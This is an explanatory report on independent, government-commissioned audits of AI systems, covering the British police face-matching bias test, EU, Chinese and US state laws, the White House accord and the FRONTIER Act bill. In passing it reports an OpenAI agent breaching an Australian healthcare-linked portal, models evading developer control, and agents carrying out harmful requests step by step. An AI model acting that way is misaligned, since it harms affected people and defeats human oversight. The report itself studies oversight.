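# Independent government-commissioned audits of AI systems for hazards: methods, independence and effectiveness

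## What is a government-commissioned audit of an AI system?

An audit of an AI system is an examination by someone outside the organisation that built or runs the system. The auditor checks the organisation's claims and judges its systems and practices against a stated standard. An audit is government-commissioned, in the full sense, when a public body orders it, chooses and pays the auditor, and receives the report. People also use the phrase more loosely for audits that the law requires a company to arrange. Much of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but a well-documented example comes from British policing.

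### A test of the police face-matching algorithm

Police in the UK can take a still from a security camera or a doorbell and search it against about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, using an algorithm that the Home Office, the interior ministry, bought from Cognitec. The ministry commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement-science institute, to test the algorithm independently in the winter of 2023, according to *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (Home Office, 2025). Officials wanted to help police understand and reduce bias, and to inform later spending. They also wanted the test for a legal reason, because British public authorities must have due regard to equality in their work. Forces that used the system needed to assure themselves that they were meeting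 that duty, according to *Police* (Jones, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament.

The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested version 5.5 of the facial recognition software, the version police were using. It followed two international standards for biometric testing and used a set of images from London's Metropolitan Police. In such a test, examiners give the algorithm photographs of people whose identity they know and check what it returns from a gallery of stored faces. The algorithm can fail by missing a person who is in the gallery, or by returning someone else when the person is not there.

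At the setting police used, the algorithm returned the true match in over 99% of searches where the gallery held one. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return a wrong face when the right one is absent. The technology reporter Tom Quinn gave the laboratory's rates as 0.04% for white subjects (about one search in 2,500), 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects (about one in 18). According to *Police*, a later answer to Parliament by Jones (2026), the Home Office had the first findings in March 2024 and the final report in April 2025. It published the report on 4 December 2025.

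### The basic terms

Evaluation, verification and audit are distinct, though the words overlap in ordinary speech. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, much as a restaurant inspector measures the temperature of a fridge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The inspector does this by going through the logbook to see whether staff checked the fridge every morning, as the owner says. An audit draws on both to reach a judgement, as when the inspector examines the whole kitchen, including its equipment, records and habits, against the hygiene code.

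A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a warm fridge. Risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. A warm fridge poses little risk if it holds bottled water, but much more if it holds chicken for a hospital ward. Likewise, a model's ability to help someone break into computer networks is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place.

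By these definitions, the laboratory's work was an evaluation. The international standards governed how to run the test but set no limit on the acceptable gap between groups, so the police and the Home Office had to judge the results against a standard (here, the equality duty). NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, sets broader requirements for an audit. It says an auditor should at least be able to evaluate claims about a system's fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls, and should also apply substantive criteria whatever the developer has claimed. Otherwise, a developer could pass by claiming very little.

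### Four questions and five forms

Any audit arrangement can be classified by who orders the audit, who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who receives the report. In the police case, the Home Office ordered the test, chose the laboratory, presumably paid it, and received the findings. The Home Office also provided the system under test, so it was both the client and the auditee (the body whose system the auditor examines).

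The last of the four questions is easy to overlook. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, but it learned of the bias only in late November 2025. That was about twenty months after the first findings, and the ICO could hardly have acted on them before it knew of them. Its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

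Different answers to the four questions give five main forms.

| Form | Who orders it | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff test the system | Public body | Public body, from its own staff | Public body | Public body |
| Government hires outside experts | Public body | Public body | Public body | Public body |
| Regulator orders an audit at the company's expense | Regulator | Regulator, by naming or approving | Company | Regulator and company |
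| Law makes the company hire an auditor | Legislature | Company, sometimes from a licensed pool | Company | Company, and whoever else the law names |
| Company volunteers | Company | Company | Usually the company | Company, and others as the contract allows |

At the ICO, government staff do the audits themselves. They have examined the use of facial recognition at Essex Police and Leicestershire Police. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes some good practice, some areas for improvement, and continuing contact while the forces carry out its recommendations. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* that the regulator was still calling on police to follow its advice in August 2026. The comparable bodies for frontier models are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center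 for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff test models before release by agreement with the developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, these tests have found safety problems that developers then dealt with before launch.

When a government lacks the skills or wants more distance, it can hire outsiders, as the Home Office did with the laboratory. The Home Office hired the same laboratory again to test a different company's algorithm, which it plans to use in a new national face-matching service, according to its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025).

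A regulator can also order an audit that the company must pay for. British financial regulators, for example, have long been able to make a bank undergo and pay for a review by a "skilled person" whom the regulator nominates or approves.

A legislature can instead require audits by law and leave each company to find its own auditor, as Illinois did for large AI developers in 2026. The obvious difficulty is the supply of auditors. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession described in the statute does not exist. Some proposals would add a licence and require companies to choose among independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government has approved to assess AI developers.

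Finally, a company may invite auditors in. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies to make a slowdown in AI development verifiable. Under the terms Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The offer is generous by the industry's standards, but Anthropic wrote the terms and could presumably change them, since no law requires them.

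### Why governments want outsiders

Anyone can test a public chatbot, and many researchers do, but they cannot see how the company ran its own tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a safeguard helps people who want to break it. Some models also run only inside the company, so the public cannot test them at all. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publishing more will not be enough, and that someone independent has to examine the private material and report on it. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments and so have some interest in recommending them, but the argument about private information does not depend on who makes it.

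A developer that judges its own product also has an interest in finding it safe enough to release, because it competes on capability and speed. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a review or sign off early. Even without pressure, members of a close-knit team may talk each other out of their doubts.

This worry became a political issue in Australia after an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system in June 2026. No one disclosed the breach until September. In October, a bipartisan parliamentary committee cited it when advising the prime minister to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI apologised and said it would support mandatory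 reporting of such incidents. Mandatory reporting would address the delay, but it would still rely on the company's own account of what happened.

Members of the public are even less able to check AI systems. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, points out that AI systems are opaque and that people often do not know when someone is using one on them. Someone wrongly identified by a facial recognition search cannot inspect the search. In the ICO's research, 53% of people named accuracy among the top factors in regulating police use of the technology, but they have no means of measuring it.

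This leaves open whether the outsider should be a private firm or a state inspector. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have the necessary expertise and agility. The NTIA also supported independent audits, but held that they do not make inspection by regulators less important. Either way, an auditor has limited power. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, stresses that audits produce information, which other people must then understand and use.

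### The stages of an audit

An audit begins by defining which system, version and harms it will cover. The laboratory examined one algorithm in one use. Cognitec responded by telling a trade publication that upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias and that its current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The upgrades do not excuse a police system that ran 5.5, but they mean the laboratory's results cannot be applied to the newer software. The scope is harder to define for a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction, and to examine the whole company as well as the model.

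The parties then agree on what the auditor can access. The laboratory needed the algorithm and a large set of faces with known identities. An auditor of a frontier developer may ask for the model's internals, training records, governance documents and interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

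Testing and inspection come next, and they reveal different problems. The laboratory could measure error rates, but not how officers used the system or its results. The Home Office responded to the findings by saying that a trained user and an investigating officer check every possible match and treat it as intelligence, never as evidence. When the police inspectorate checked, it found that some investigators did not know this rule. Some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage.

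Before finishing an audit, auditors commonly show the auditee a draft so that it can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditees a structured chance to do this, while protecting the conclusions from undue influence. This stage can be slow. Thirteen months passed between the laboratory's initial findings and its final report, while officials discussed the results with the laboratory and the risks with policing experts. Police kept using the algorithm during that time. Jones said ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, seven months after the initial findings.

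The report should give the scope, the conclusions and the reasoning, any recommendations, and how much confidence the evidence deserves. Often there are two versions, a full one for the company's board or a regulator and a shorter one for the public, and the wording of the shorter one matters. In its summary of a study of a police facial recognition algorithm, the Home Office conceded that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the full study found a false positive rate for Black women almost 100 times that for white women at certain settings. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, found the report's language technical but thought it was clear that police had deployed the technology without adequate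 safeguards.

Corrective action is any change that an auditor recommends, or an authority orders, to remove or reduce a hazard. In this case, after police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, their national council ordered a higher match threshold, the score a stored photograph must reach before the system returns it. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the change significantly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and police leaders reversed the decision the next month. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups.

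Follow-up means checking later what has changed. The government gave this task to the police inspectorate and asked it to examine whether the bias had affected people. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. In November 2026, the inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that officers had relied too heavily on its results in a small number of cases. Earlier that month, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government had promised a new law and an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

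## Which governments order or require AI audits today?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires developers of frontier models to undergo independent audits, though Illinois has enacted one that will from 2028. The European Commission comes closer to commissioning audits, because since August 2026 it has been able to examine general-purpose AI models itself or appoint experts to do so. Most other arrangements are voluntary, exist only as bills, or set rules for auditors whom no one is yet required to hire.

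### Powers already in force

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies often build into their products. The Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is meeting its legal obligations, if the information the provider has supplied is not enough to tell. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a panel of independent scientists has raised an alert. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU.

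The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore orders the evaluation, chooses who does it and receives the results. Presumably it also pays, since Article 92 does not charge the provider.

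However, the article sets no schedule. The Commission may evaluate a model but never has to, so a model could go from release to retirement without a Commission evaluation. For routine oversight, the EU relies mainly on developers' reports about themselves. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the Californian and New York laws, under which developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

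China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, also let the authorities inspect services that companies offer to the public. Under Article 19, the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and must give the inspectors the technical help they need. The measures do not apply to models that a company builds but never offers to the public. The inspectors are independent of the company but not of the government, whose rules for these services cover political content as well as safety.

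The main American law already in force is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, meaning their written rules for finding and limiting severe risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators took part. It seems that a developer could meet this reporting requirement by stating that none did.

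California has other ways of learning about problems. The California Governor's Office (2025) lists a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, protection for whistleblowers, and a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the underlying approach as one in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies have powers to verify what the companies claim. Incident reports and whistleblowers help only after something has gone wrong or an employee has decided to speak, whereas an audit is meant to find problems without either. Singer and colleagues concede that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

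New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended act as following the same template as California's law, and neither law requires annual audits.

### Illinois: the first compulsory audits

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and differs from the laws in California and New York in requiring annual independent audits.

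The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Computing power is easy to define but is only a proxy for danger. A developer that reached the same capabilities with less computing power would not have to retain an auditor.

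The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. This section requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and issue a report with each new frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is therefore a compliance audit, and it covers rules the developer wrote for itself. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. But the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass by following them.

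The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. No state body has to approve the choice, so the developer initially decides whether its auditor is competent. The report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the method, and the lead auditor must sign it.

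The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict how the auditor handles these materials, including by requiring the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and by limiting note-taking and copying.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns permit.

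It is less clear whether the state will see the whole report. Officials can request access, but the audit provisions allow the developer to redact their copy too. Another part of the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might sometimes hold one, but the audit provisions do not plainly give it the right to demand one. If officials receive only a redacted copy, they will learn little more than the public can from the company's website.

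A developer could meet its Illinois duties by complying with a federal law or rule instead, if the state designates one. That law or rule must require independent audits substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter, so a voluntary federal pledge would not qualify.

### Rules for auditors before there are audits

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

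In a press release from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney presented SB 813, which he wrote, as the first state framework for outside assessments of AI safety risks. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs), how to judge them, and when to suspend or end a designation, according to the text on the legislative tracker GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider each applicant's technical skill, how it manages conflicts of interest, and its independence from the companies it assesses. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

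A designated IVO will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require it to report what it found at any company. It also states explicitly that developers do not have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. The one inducement is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the agency's standards is relevant to the case, although not conclusive. A developer worried about lawsuits might buy an audit for that reason.

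AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which the same agency must open by 1 January 2029, according to the text of the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, no one may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. Covered audits examine the controls that a company needs in order to comply with California law, so a purely technical test of a model would probably fall outside the ban. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on such laws, overstates the ban in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by describing it as covering any unregistered AI audit.

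To register, an auditor only has to pay a fee and supply its contact details, certifications, a short description of its services and its standard procedure. The agency then publishes the details with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The duties that follow registration are more demanding. The auditor may not have a relationship with the audited company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, may not audit its own work, and may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards.

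According to CalMatters' text of the law, the auditor's report must state the audit's scope and results, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and disclose any gaps in the evidence or access. The report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require publication. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

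Virginia has taken a smaller step with HB 797, which directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend legislation. Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill to come before legislators in early 2027.

These laws could make it easier to require audits later, since legislators could refer to a list of recognised auditors instead of creating their own. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) quoted Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, as predicting that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". That may prove true of new bills, but the first audits that any state law requires are due in Illinois in 2028, possibly a year before California's register opens. The register will not be used to vet the Illinois auditors, because it covers only audits of compliance with California law.

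### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied on AI companies to submit their models voluntarily. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the administration before releasing them to the public, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, leads the evaluations of the models' capabilities and security, but it cannot order a developer to hand over a model.

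An executive order of 2 June 2026 made federal reviews more formal but kept them voluntary. Newsday reported that President Donald Trump had cancelled an earlier signing event because he disliked the previous text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the previous draft proposed 90 days for government review and the signed order cut this to 30. A shorter review leaves testers less time to find problems and developers less time to fix them before release.

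The government also kept the details confidential. In September, three months after the order, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework for these reviews. The signatories, who describe themselves as advocates for AI policy that benefits the American public, objected to the secrecy but not to the reviews themselves. Their complaint is reasonable, because unless the framework is public, outsiders cannot tell what counts as a satisfactory result or what happens after a bad one.

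Outside auditors, as distinct from government testers, entered federal policy on 29 September 2026, when Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they function, and have a board committee consider the reports of internal and external auditors. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign.

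The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published one after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

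Awkwardly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for the controls they will assess. An auditor hired in December could point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but it would then come close to judging standards it had helped to write. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government, so a company could meet them all and still keep the findings private.

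The accord's audits are only loosely government-commissioned. The White House got the companies to commit to audits and dates, but each company hires its own auditor, presumably at its own expense, and the report goes to members of the company's board. The accord should bring auditors into six large companies a year before Illinois requires any audits, and it may show whether there are enough competent auditors.

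Testing in Britain also depends on developers' consent. The government created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 as part of its science ministry, without an act of Parliament. The institute studies and tests the most serious risks of advanced models, such as their usefulness for cyberattacks or for making chemical and biological weapons. It began with no legal right to demand access to a model and no power to block a release or order a fix. It can warn a developer or a minister, but it relies on them to act. The Commission, by contrast, can fine a provider that refuses it access.

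### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a bill in Congress, would make audits compulsory across the United States. It is the most detailed American design for compulsory audits. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it has six sponsors, three from each party. The bill tracker LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since its referral to two House committees that day. If both chambers don't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

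The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold for a frontier model as Illinois, 10²⁶ operations, and divides the larger developers into two tiers by their finances over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The lower tier would cover some companies that the Illinois act misses, since a laboratory that has spent $1 billion and recently started selling its product could qualify years before its annual revenue passed $500 million.

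The bill would require every large developer to have an annual audit of whether it had complied with its own framework. These provisions follow the Illinois wording closely. The company would pick and pay the auditor, within similar limits on conflicts of interest, and publish a redacted report within 30 days. The bill adds a safeguard against excessive redaction by requiring a developer that redacts a publication to send a full copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the official who would run the system.

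Very large developers would also face an adequacy assessment, in which a licensed IVO would judge whether their framework and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level by weighing a model's risks against its benefits. The IVO would assess both the models a company releases and those it uses only internally. It would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks warranted it. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it before the government saw it. The company would then have to respond to the recommendations within a fixed timetable.

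To obtain a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would describe the organisation's tests and measures, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the company had carried it out, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

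The grounds for losing a licence are stricter than California's. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence, or relied on methods that technology had made obsolete. Revocation would also be required if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps also to recommend more corrections than needed.

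The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also let the Under Secretary order an additional assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example to check an earlier finding or to examine a model after a serious incident. This power is closer to a government-commissioned audit in the full sense. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model.

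The first adequacy report might come about two years after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have up to a year after the first IVO with capacity for the work was licensed to retain one, and the first report could follow six months later. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the developers' duty would never start. The bill does provide for an annual report to Congress on the supply of IVOs, which would reveal any shortage.

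Another weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must take account of advances in efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the thresholds, because they let developers train dangerous models with less computing power. Congress would have to pass another act to lower a threshold that had become too high.

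### The regimes compared

The table applies the four questions to each regime. A dash means that the law requires no audit.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who orders the examination | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force; Commission may act at its discretion | European Commission | Commission, from its staff or outside experts | Presumably the Commission | Commission |
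| China, Interim Measures, Article 19 | In force; authorities may inspect | State authorities | State authorities | Presumably the state | State authorities |
| California SB 53 | In force | – | – | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 1 January 2028 | Legislature, every year | Company | Company | Company; redacted copy to the state and the public |
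| California SB 813 (IVO standards) | Enacted; agency's rules due by 1 January 2028 | – | – | – | – |
| California AB 1405 (auditor register) | Enacted; register due by 1 January 2029 | – | – | – | – |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; study of licensing only | – | – | – | – |
| CAISI testing | Voluntary; under way | Government, with the company's consent | Government, from its own staff | Presumably the government | Government |
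| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Company, by a pledge to the White House | Company | Presumably the company | Committee of the company's board |
| UK AI Security Institute testing | Voluntary; under way | Government, with the company's consent | Government, from its own staff | Presumably the government | Government |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Proposed; in committee | Congress, every year | Company | Company | Company and Under Secretary; redacted copy to the public |
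| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (in addition) | Proposed; in committee | Congress, at least every six months; Under Secretary at any time | Company, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the company | Under Secretary and company together; redacted copy to the public |

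## What hazards does an audit look for, and against what standard?

The same frontier model might mark homework for one customer and maintain servers for another, so it is hard to decide which harms an audit should cover and what standard to judge them against.

### The harms in scope

Brundage and colleagues sort the harms into four categories. Intentional misuse means people using AI to do damage, such as breaking into networks, making biological weapons or committing fraud. Unintended behaviour means a system doing something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files. This category includes loss of human control, even if the system was coherently pursuing a goal, because no human intended it. Information security covers sabotage and the theft of user data or of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to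 run a copy. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI without clear misuse or malfunction, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that did no very significant harm, such as invented citations in a textbook. This check is useful, but it can't reveal kinds of harm that haven't happened yet. They left out structural risks, such as people gradually losing skills that they hand over to AI, because they wanted harms that an auditor can link directly to what a company did or failed to do.

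Laws and company policies cover less. The table compares them, and its last column applies the same categories to the FRONTIER Act, the bill pending in Congress. The EU code is a set of commitments developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Risk category | Company policies | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
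| Intentional misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully | Partly |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly | Partly | Fully | Partly |
| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully | Partly |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly | No | Partly | No |

The choice of systems to audit matters as much as the choice of harms, because a finding can be true of the system tested but misleading about the company. A developer may control its public chatbot well but not an internal model with wider permissions. An auditor may test one configuration just before the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, as when a model refuses harmful requests in a chat but carries them out in small steps as an agent.

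### What the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic

The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the things on a short list:

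- given help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere and risks from lawful federal government activity. A fall in share prices does not count as a loss of property.

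Many serious harms fall outside this definition. If a chatbot contributed to hundreds of suicides over a year, each after a separate conversation, the deaths would not count as a single incident. The same applies to a fraud that takes $300 from each of five million people, unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. Political disinformation and discrimination are not on the list. The bill would not cover the biased face-matching algorithm that British police used, both because it is not a general-purpose model and because a wrongful police stop is not a listed harm.

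A narrow definition is easier to administer because it covers fewer risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, examined a similarly narrow definition in a policy blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026. Khan considered the focus on extreme risks defensible, because those are the risks that could cause catastrophes, but also convenient for developers, whose products more often raise problems of privacy, discrimination and fraud. However, people could easily mistake a favourable audit under such a law for a general certificate of safety.

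### Tracing a hazard back from a loss

An auditor can't tell what to test from a category like "unintended behaviour". Safety engineers use hazard analysis to work that out. Many older methods start with a part that might fail and trace the consequences. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that this misses accidents in which the parts interact badly even though none has failed.

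*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, which produces a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer registers a landing and disables the thruster, as its designers had programmed it to do after touchdown, and the lander crashes.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use widely in aviation, is a method for anticipating such accidents. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides it into four steps: define the losses and hazards, map who controls what, find the control actions that would be unsafe, and work out why someone or something might take them. To see how an auditor could apply it to AI, suppose a hospital lets an AI agent run commands on its servers to install updates and clear faults.

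The analysis starts with losses, meaning anything the people concerned would find unacceptable. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, suggest listing everyone the system affects, asking what they value, and identifying a loss that corresponds to each value. Patients, for example, value their health and privacy, so the losses include injury to a patient and a leak of medical records.

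In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, and that the people who design or run the system can prevent. Here the hazard is that nurses cannot see the medication records of patients they are treating. This might hurt no one on a quiet night, but in worse circumstances a nurse could give a patient a drug that the patient is allergic to. "The agent malfunctions" would be a poor hazard because it names one component and would lead the analyst to overlook other causes. The analyst inverts the hazard to get a safety constraint: nurses must be able to see the records whenever they are treating patients. The analyst then adds a constraint for when prevention fails, that staff must notice an outage and switch to a backup in time.

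The next step is to map the controls. The hospital's IT managers decide which commands the agent may run by itself, and a technician must approve all others. The agent sends commands to the servers, and a monitoring program reports their state back to it. Each of these controllers acts on assumptions about the system, which can be wrong, as the spacecraft's were.

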